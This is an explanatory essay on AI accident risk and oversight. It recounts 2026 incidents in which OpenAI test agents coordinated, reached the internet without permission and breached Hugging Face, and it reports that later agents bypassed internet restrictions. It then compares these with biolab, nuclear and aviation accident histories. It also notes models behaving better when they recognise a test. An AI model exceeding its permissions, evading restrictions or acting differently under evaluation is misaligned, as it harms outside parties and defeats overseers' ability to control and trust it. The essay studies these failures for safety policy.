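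OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents meant no harm and were trying to pass the test, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed they needed more. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. Some agents recognised that what they were doing was probably unauthorised and carried on. Other people's interests did little to restrain them, which comes close to the loose meaning of "psychopathic".

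OpenAI had plenty of expertise, but some of what its staff knew didn't reach the people who needed it. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. When the company dealt with a related security problem in early July, the people in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

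Other companies besides OpenAI have reported similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and Meta said its models had broken into real systems during testing.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, within limits. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Redwood Research praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so they couldn't determine why OpenAI's staff had missed the signs in May and June.

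OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. In August it announced that it had stopped part of this training for two weeks, and it postponed its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models and reportedly shelved a release planned for October.

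These pauses show that leading developers will sometimes give up time and money for safety, though OpenAI and Anthropic did so only after their agents had reached other people's systems. Some of their researchers doubt this is enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, Axios reports.

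### What the accidents can show

The incidents are strong evidence that expertise doesn't guarantee care, but weak evidence about how careful experts are compared with beginners. Leading laboratories run the most capable systems in very large numbers, and some of the accidents happened because the laboratories were testing for dangerous abilities. A small company with a weaker model might take fewer precautions and still do less damage.

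Large laboratories may also be more likely to notice and report what goes wrong. Suppose a leading laboratory discloses half of its incidents and an inexperienced developer discloses one in twenty. If both publish the same number of reports, the inexperienced developer has had ten times as many incidents. Nobody knows the real proportions. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly, and that it wasn't alone.

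The accident at OpenAI also weakens one of Howard's arguments. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, because models do harm only when people use them. Yet the model mainly responsible for the attack was still inside the company. Howard could reply that running a test counts as use, but a law that covered only products sold to the public would not have applied to that test. Barak's warning about closed settings fits the case better, since the problem grew for weeks inside OpenAI and the public learned of it through the victim.

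### More checkers without more builders

A developer can have more people check its models without helping anyone build a rival. In a staged release, it first gives a model to a small group, corrects the faults they find and then lets more people use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September 2026 before offering it to paying customers more widely. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The developer can pause or reverse the release at each stage, as long as it hasn't published the weights.

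But a staged release begins only after the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also need to see how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

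In October, Anthropic began giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six people from METR received company computers, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and details of the models' architecture are generally off limits. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a cut was unjustified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission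 to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, he said, whereas six people would struggle to read everything a frontier laboratory produces. Bank examiners also work for the state, while Anthropic chose METR itself. Asawa and Gonzalez had complained in June that laboratories decided who could evaluate them, what the evaluators could study and how much the public would learn. Anthropic has given up much of its control over publication, but it still chooses its evaluator.

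In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms give less than the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. The effect on safety will depend on how the company responds when evaluators find something serious. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

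### Which developers the laws cover

Governments can make some checks compulsory, but their laws on frontier AI mostly concern large developers. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models, including testing and reporting serious incidents, on those that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose one if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Smaller models carry lighter duties. Under guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

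California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its law to follow California's approach, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

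In early December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but in November one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Because of its threshold, the bill would also leave out small developers, although a state could choose to cover them.

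These thresholds exclude nearly everyone who would count as inexperienced in this debate. A hospital that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on medical notes would fall far below them, as would a programmer who releases a popular agent that runs on other companies' models. Other laws, such as those on medical products or privacy, may still apply. Exempting small developers also has practical advantages. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

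The exemption makes sense while only large developers can build systems capable of a catastrophe, but fixed thresholds will become outdated as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today will take 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. A newcomer could then match today's most capable models while staying below all these limits. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can partly correct for this by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk.

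## What happened when other dangerous technologies spread to more people?

Before AI, biology, nuclear engineering and aviation also spread from a few experienced organisations to many newer ones, and their accident records go back decades. These records are easy to misread because accidents per participant can fall while the total number of accidents rises.

Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in any year. Together they will average two accidents a year. If the number of laboratories grows to 500 and each one's risk halves to 1%, they will average five accidents a year, 2.5 times as many as before. The total falls only if the risk per participant shrinks by a larger factor than the number of participants grows.

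Whether the accident rate or the total number of accidents matters more depends on who can get hurt. A pilot deciding whether to fly wants to know the risk per hour. If a germ could start a pandemic, or an AI system could escape its developers' control, an accident at any laboratory could hurt anyone, so the total matters more. But more laboratories may also develop more vaccines, so a rise in accidents doesn't prove that an expansion was a mistake.

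### Laboratories for dangerous germs

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two American senators and several journalists. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five of them died, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007). Keith Rhodes was chief technologist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

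The government concluded that it had too few places to study such germs safely, and paid for many more. Laboratories at biosafety level 3 handle germs that can spread through the air and kill, such as anthrax. Those at level 4 handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola, which often have no vaccine or treatment. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) criticises the lack of an overall plan, since each agency funded the laboratories it thought it needed.

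The table shows GAO figures for the growth of the level 3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and of the programme that oversaw them.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access to listed germs | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Programme budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

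Universities added the most laboratories, increasing their total from 120 to 474. Each inspector had about 17 laboratories to cover in 2004 and 49 in 2008. The expected number of accidents would have stayed the same only if the risk at each laboratory had fallen by about 70%, and nobody measured whether it did.

The number of laboratories tripled, but the risk may have grown much less. A "laboratory" in these figures can be one room or a whole suite, and the number of people with access rose by only 24%. If accidents depend mainly on how many people handle germs, the laboratory count overstates the increase in risk.

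GAO's statements about newcomers became more cautious. In 2007 Rhodes told Congress that the risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. Two years later, GAO wrote that nobody knew how the risks at new and established laboratories compared. The incidents it examined don't suggest that newcomers were riskier. One was a power cut at a new level 4 building, but the building belonged to the CDC, one of the most experienced institutions in the field. Another was the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright, a long-established British research site.

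Texas A&M University failed to report that its staff had been in contact with dangerous germs in 2006. Experts told GAO that many incidents at other laboratories probably go unreported because most do no serious harm. Underreporting makes it hard to learn from near misses or compare laboratories' records.

After 2001, Congress required anyone who possessed the listed germs to register and required the FBI to check the people who would handle them. The government later clarified what counts as an exposure and set up a hotline for anonymous reports. But it never created the single body that GAO recommended to assess the combined risk of all the laboratories. White House security staff disagreed with the recommendation in 2012, and GAO lists it as closed and not implemented.

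The expansion has since become international. Koblentz (2023), a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, told Congress that the number of level 4 laboratories in operation, planned or under construction had risen from 59 in 23 countries in 2021 to 69 in 27 countries in 2023. Most of the new construction is in Asia, and about three-quarters of operating laboratories are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, said many of the Asian countries scored poorly on managing the risks, King's College London reported at the time. No comprehensive list of level 3 laboratories exists, so CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* looked for them through their published research. Without a reliable count, nobody can calculate the number of accidents per laboratory worldwide.

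### SARS infections in three laboratories

The respiratory disease SARS killed nearly 800 people before health authorities stopped it in July 2003. By then many laboratories had samples of the virus, and over the following year it infected workers at three of them.

In September 2003 a graduate student working on West Nile virus in Singapore caught SARS from a contaminated sample. Investigators blamed poor laboratory practice. In December a senior scientist at a military laboratory in Taiwan caught SARS while cleaning up spilled waste. Neither infected anyone else, although the Taiwanese scientist travelled to a conference in Singapore before he fell ill.

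The infections at China's national virology institute in Beijing were more serious. Two researchers fell ill in the spring of 2004, apparently after colleagues moved virus out of the high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing they had killed it. One of them, a student, infected her mother and a nurse, and the nurse infected others. Nine people became ill, and the student's mother died. Officials stopped the outbreak by tracing and isolating hundreds of people who might have caught the virus.

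The Singapore case fits the worry about inexperience better than the other two. The Taiwanese scientist was a veteran in a laboratory with the highest level of containment, and the Beijing institute was at the centre of China's response to infectious disease. All three laboratories had begun studying a virus that was unknown to science a year earlier. More laboratories studying it meant more chances of an escape, even though many of the people involved were experts.

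These escapes were easier to contain because SARS patients are usually most infectious after they become visibly ill, which gives doctors time to isolate them. The same three mistakes with a germ that spreads before symptoms appear could have started an epidemic.

### The anthrax letters and the expert insider

Seven years after the anthrax letters, the FBI alleged that the "sole culprit" was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine for American troops. According to GAO, he examined spores from the letters for the investigation, passed a lie-detector test and, in 2003, shared the Defense Department's highest award for civilian staff.

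Ivins died of a drug overdose in July 2008, so no court heard the case. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not prove where the spores came from.

If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a small expert group would include, so keeping out beginners would not have stopped him. The Army's own screening did not reliably identify him as a risk either. In November 2007 his superiors barred him from the high-containment laboratories, but that same month the Army certified him under a programme meant to check that staff were trustworthy.

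The government's response to the letters gave more people the kind of access that Ivins had. GAO warns that as the number of laboratories grows, so does the number of people with the expertise to misuse dangerous germs. It adds that laboratories can't keep a complete inventory of germs, because germs multiply and a worker could remove a tiny sample without anyone noticing. An employee who copies an AI model's weights presents a similar problem, because the original stays in place.

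### Accidental chain reactions

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can happen when too much uranium or plutonium collects in one place, or when a nearby object reflects escaping neutrons back into the material. It rarely causes much of an explosion, but the burst of radiation can kill anyone close by.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (2000) describes 60 of these accidents. Twenty-two happened in plants that processed nuclear material, and the rest in experiments and research reactors. The review leaves out large power reactors. The table gives some examples, and its entries for 1955 and July 1956 follow an American government list, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*.

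| Date | Place | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1946 | Los Alamos, New Mexico | A physicist's screwdriver slipped as he lowered a reflector over plutonium by hand | 1 |
| November 1955 | Test reactor, Idaho | An operator used the wrong shutdown method and the core melted | 0 |
| July 1956 | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Staff brought pieces of uranium together too quickly | 0 |
| December 1958 | Los Alamos, New Mexico | A stirrer changed the shape of a layer of plutonium solution in a tank | 1 |
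| July 1964 | Wood River Junction, Rhode Island | A worker poured concentrated uranium solution into an unsuitable tank | 1 |
| September 1999 | Tokaimura, Japan | Workers used buckets to put too much uranium solution into a tank | 2 |

The plants had no recorded accident before 1953. Fifteen of their 22 accidents happened between 1957 and 1965, as the United States and the Soviet Union expanded production, and only six happened in the following 34 years. The Los Alamos review attributes the rise to growing production without enough attention to safety, and the later fall to lessons from the accidents and to specialist staff whose job was to prevent more. The figures can't show how much safer each operation became, because nobody counted the operations.

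Part of the improvement came from changes that protected people who made mistakes. Engineers replaced wide tanks with narrow ones, from which so many neutrons escape that a chain reaction can't start. Thick walls and distance helped protect workers when one did start. *Criticality Accidents*, an American summary, covers 25 accidents that killed six people in total. Nine of the accidents happened behind heavy shielding and three in remote buildings. Owners also had a growing financial reason to take care. According to the American Nuclear Society, accidents since the mid-1970s have usually led to very long shutdowns, and some plants never reopened.

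Secrecy slowed this learning. Thirteen of the 22 plant accidents happened in the Soviet Union or Russia, and foreign engineers learned the details of most of them only after the Cold War. Meanwhile, American and Soviet workers had been making similar mistakes with similar tanks.

Publishing the lessons also didn't guarantee that they reached everyone who needed them. The company at Tokaimura had processed uranium for years, but the three workers had little experience with the more enriched fuel they were preparing that day and little training in how a chain reaction starts. The company had also replaced the officially approved method with a quicker one. By then, specialists had known for four decades that pouring a solution of such fuel into a wide tank was dangerous.

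### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which feeds the explosion, but they expected the more common lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. Lithium-7 also produced tritium under the intense neutron bombardment. Radioactive fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

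The designers were among the most experienced in the world and had successfully tested a large hydrogen device in 1952. They made their mistake because they did not know enough about lithium-7, and more care over the rest of the design would not have corrected it. A second laboratory with the same belief about lithium-7 would probably have made the same mistake.

It is harder to tell whether wider scrutiny would have caught the error. Outside physicists might have asked for better measurements of lithium-7, but secrecy kept nearly all of them away from the design. Officials kept ships out of a much larger area during later tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

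### Would more nuclear states be safer?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. He reasoned that governments start wars when they expect to gain from them. A government can't expect to gain from attacking a country that might destroy its cities in return, so even weak or reckless leaders will hold back. A new nuclear state doesn't need many weapons to deter an attack, he argued, as long as an enemy can't be sure of destroying them all first.

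Scott Sagan, who later debated Waltz in a book they wrote together, objects that armed forces are large organisations with routines and interests of their own. Officers may favour striking first, leave weapons exposed because moving them is inconvenient, or hide mistakes that would embarrass their unit. He expects these problems to be worse in new nuclear states with weak civilian control of the army.

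Sagan's evidence came mostly from the United States. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how a guard in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He set off an alarm that was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan argues that new nuclear powers are unlikely to avoid such mistakes if even the most experienced one made them.

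Events since then partly support both of them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. Waltz's supporters can point out that the war stayed small, and Sagan's supporters can reply that it still happened. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan didn't retaliate, and India dismissed three officers.

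The number of nuclear states is also a poor guide to how many chances there are for an accident. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, even though Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. A new state with twenty warheads might handle each one less safely than the United States did and still have far fewer accidents.

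Waltz's argument is about deliberate attacks. Fear of retaliation can restrain a leader who is choosing whether to start a war, but it can't prevent a false alarm caused by faulty wiring. Nor can it deter an AI developer who doesn't realise that a system is misaligned, so Sagan's argument applies more directly to accidents with AI. Waltz's is closer to Altman's hope that many AI systems would keep a deliberate wrongdoer in check.

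### Reactor owners after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. They corrected it in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

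The owners of American nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sends teams, including experienced staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. It also collects reports of mishaps, passes on the lessons, and checks how companies train their operators. It shares its plant ratings privately with the companies' chief executives, who see how they compare with their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account.

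A simple model shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose that people learn from experience, so that the risk of an accident on the nth run of a dangerous operation is p/√n. The expected number of accidents in N runs is then about

2p√N

If four companies each carry out a quarter of the runs and learn only from their own, each expects 2p√(N/4) accidents. Their total is 4p√N, twice what a single company doing all the work would expect. With 100 companies, the total is ten times the single company's. If the companies share every lesson immediately, the total returns to 2p√N, however many companies there are. In this model, dividing the work adds accidents only because each company has to relearn the same lessons.

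American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in the early 1980s, and none has melted since 1979. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government tightened its own rules at the same time. Its inspections also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

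The companies that owned reactors had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that each company knew a second accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. There were also few owners, and each needed a government licence, so nobody could run a reactor without the others knowing. The largest AI companies could set up a similar body, but it would be much harder to bring in everyone who downloads and modifies a model.

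### Home-built aircraft

Light aviation has the best figures of any of these fields on what happens when amateurs build dangerous machines. American law has had a category for amateur-built aircraft since 1952. The builder must do more than half of the work, for education or recreation, though most now start from a commercial kit. The number of active amateur-built aircraft rose from 16,700 in 2001 to 21,300 in 2010, according to *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate aircraft.

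Over that decade, amateur-built aircraft had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per flight hour as comparable aircraft, and about four times as many fatal ones. The gap stayed about the same while the fleet grew. In 2011, amateur-built aircraft had 224 accidents, in which 67 people died.

Builders' workmanship explains only part of this. Structural failures were uncommon. The most frequent problems were engine failure and loss of control in the air, which together made up 46% of accidents with amateur-built aircraft, compared with 28% for the other aircraft. Some engines stopped in the first few hours because of mistakes such as wrongly installed fuel lines or crimped vents. The NTSB notes that testing the fuel system before the first flight could have found these faults.

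Amateur-built aircraft were especially dangerous on their early flights. Of those that crashed between 2001 and 2010 and had known flying hours, 9% had flown for less than ten hours, compared with 0.3% of the other aircraft. But even if all those early accidents had been prevented, the overall accident rate for amateur-built aircraft would still have been more than twice as high as for comparable aircraft, so problems in the first few hours of flight can't be the main explanation.

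Pilots in accidents involving amateur-built aircraft had typically flown for 1,000 hours, compared with 810 for pilots in the comparison group. But they had less experience with the particular kind of aircraft, 61 hours compared with 152. The studies of software authorship similarly found that experience with a particular file mattered more than experience in general.

In 2011, 125 of the 227 amateur-built aircraft that had accidents (55%) belonged to people who had bought them used, although only 23.5% of owners surveyed that year had bought theirs used. Fourteen of the used aircraft crashed on the new owner's first flight, while ten newly built aircraft crashed on their first flight. The survey may not represent all owners, but the NTSB offers a plausible explanation. Builders are supposed to use their test flights to write a manual describing how the aircraft behaves, but nobody checks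 that they do. A buyer without a manual has to discover the aircraft's faults while flying it. Someone who downloads a modified AI model without a record of how its developer tested it is in much the same position.

The rules mostly limit who can get hurt. For the first 25 to 40 hours, the pilot normally flies alone and must keep away from towns and busy airspace. The builder then declares the tests complete, and no official has to see the results. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, have inspectors review the test records and allow a second qualified pilot on some test flights. The FAA began allowing the second pilot in 2014.

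A fixed maximum number of fatal accidents obliges a field such as private flying to become safer as it grows, whereas a target for the accident rate would allow deaths to rise with flying. For small private aircraft as a whole, officials track the rate, which *Fatal Accident Reduction* (Elliott, 2026) provisionally puts at 0.61 per 100,000 hours for 2025, the lowest on record. For experimental aircraft, most of which are amateur-built, the FAA sets a maximum number of fatal accidents each year. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents the builders, reports 42 in the year to September 2025, one below the maximum (EAA, 2026). Amateur-built aircraft accounted for 29 of them, about the same as before, while experimental aircraft as a whole flew more hours.

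### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born the following year.

He Jiankui created gene-edited babies using CRISPR, a method from 2012 that made gene editing cheap and easy enough for ordinary biology laboratories. Within a few years, many scientists could have attempted the same thing. At an international meeting in December 2015, leading researchers had declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. But the declaration was not binding, and it took only one scientist who disagreed to go ahead, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

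He Jiankui was in some ways an outsider to the work, since he had trained in physics and had no medical qualification. Other scientists who examined his data found that he hadn't reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and that the edit might have reached only some of the twins' cells. The children also had little need for the edit, because fertility clinics could already safely keep a father's HIV from infecting his child. More experienced embryologists could have told him all this. Some foreign scientists who knew of his plans urged him to stop, but none of them warned the public.

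A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting gene-edited human embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos and implant them, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended a way for scientists to report unsafe or illegal editing, which people who knew about He's work could have used had it existed earlier.

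Supporters of a small pool can point out that the restraint of thousands of scientists didn't prevent the experiment. Opponents can reply that most scientists held back, even though the tools were cheap and no international law required them to. The harm was also easier to contain because He's decision directly affected three children, and other scientists had time to react before anyone copied him. By contrast, published model weights would spread before any court could act.

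### How far the comparison holds

Society survived all these failures, and most of the safety improvements came after them. Engineers designed narrower tanks because workers died beside wide ones, and reactor owners began to share their mistakes after a core melted. If a misaligned AI system could do irreversible harm, developers would have to learn first from smaller failures, or from systems too weak to cause a disaster. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may have been failures of this kind, if weaker systems go wrong in the same ways as stronger ones.

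Looking to history also introduces a bias, because nobody would be left to study a technology that had killed everyone. Past technologies will therefore always look survivable to the people examining them. We would see the same reassuring absence of nuclear war since 1945 whether the chance of avoiding one had been 95% or 30%.

Materials were scarce in the nuclear cases. Enriched uranium and plutonium have to be made in large, conspicuous factories, which governments can count. The chips and electricity needed to train a frontier AI model resemble uranium in this respect. A finished model is more like a germ, because anyone who obtains one copy can make more. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to frontier training, and the biological record is a better guide to the spread of open weights. Aircraft resemble neither, since a badly built aeroplane can't copy itself and can kill only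 its pilot and a few other people.

The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that somebody documented. GAO chose its laboratory incidents partly because much information was available, and declined to generalise from them to other laboratories. If thousands of newcomers had joined a field and little had gone wrong, auditors would have had no reason to investigate it, so the record may exaggerate the danger of letting people in. Secrecy biases the record the other way, since closed programmes run by a few experts could hide their accidents and may therefore look safer than they were. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

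In most of these fields, governments knew who was taking part. Reactor owners needed licences, and aircraft builders had to register their machines and pass an inspection. This let regulators count accidents, send warnings and require tests. Most people who fine-tune AI models don't register with anyone, so a regulator who discovered a dangerous flaw would have no list of people to warn.

The machines in these cases also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them. A crimped fuel line fails on the ground as readily as in the air, so a simple test before take-off can find it. But OpenAI and Apollo Research found that some AI models behave better when they recognise a test. An AI developer could therefore copy every precaution that worked for aircraft and reactors and still approve a system that behaves differently in use.
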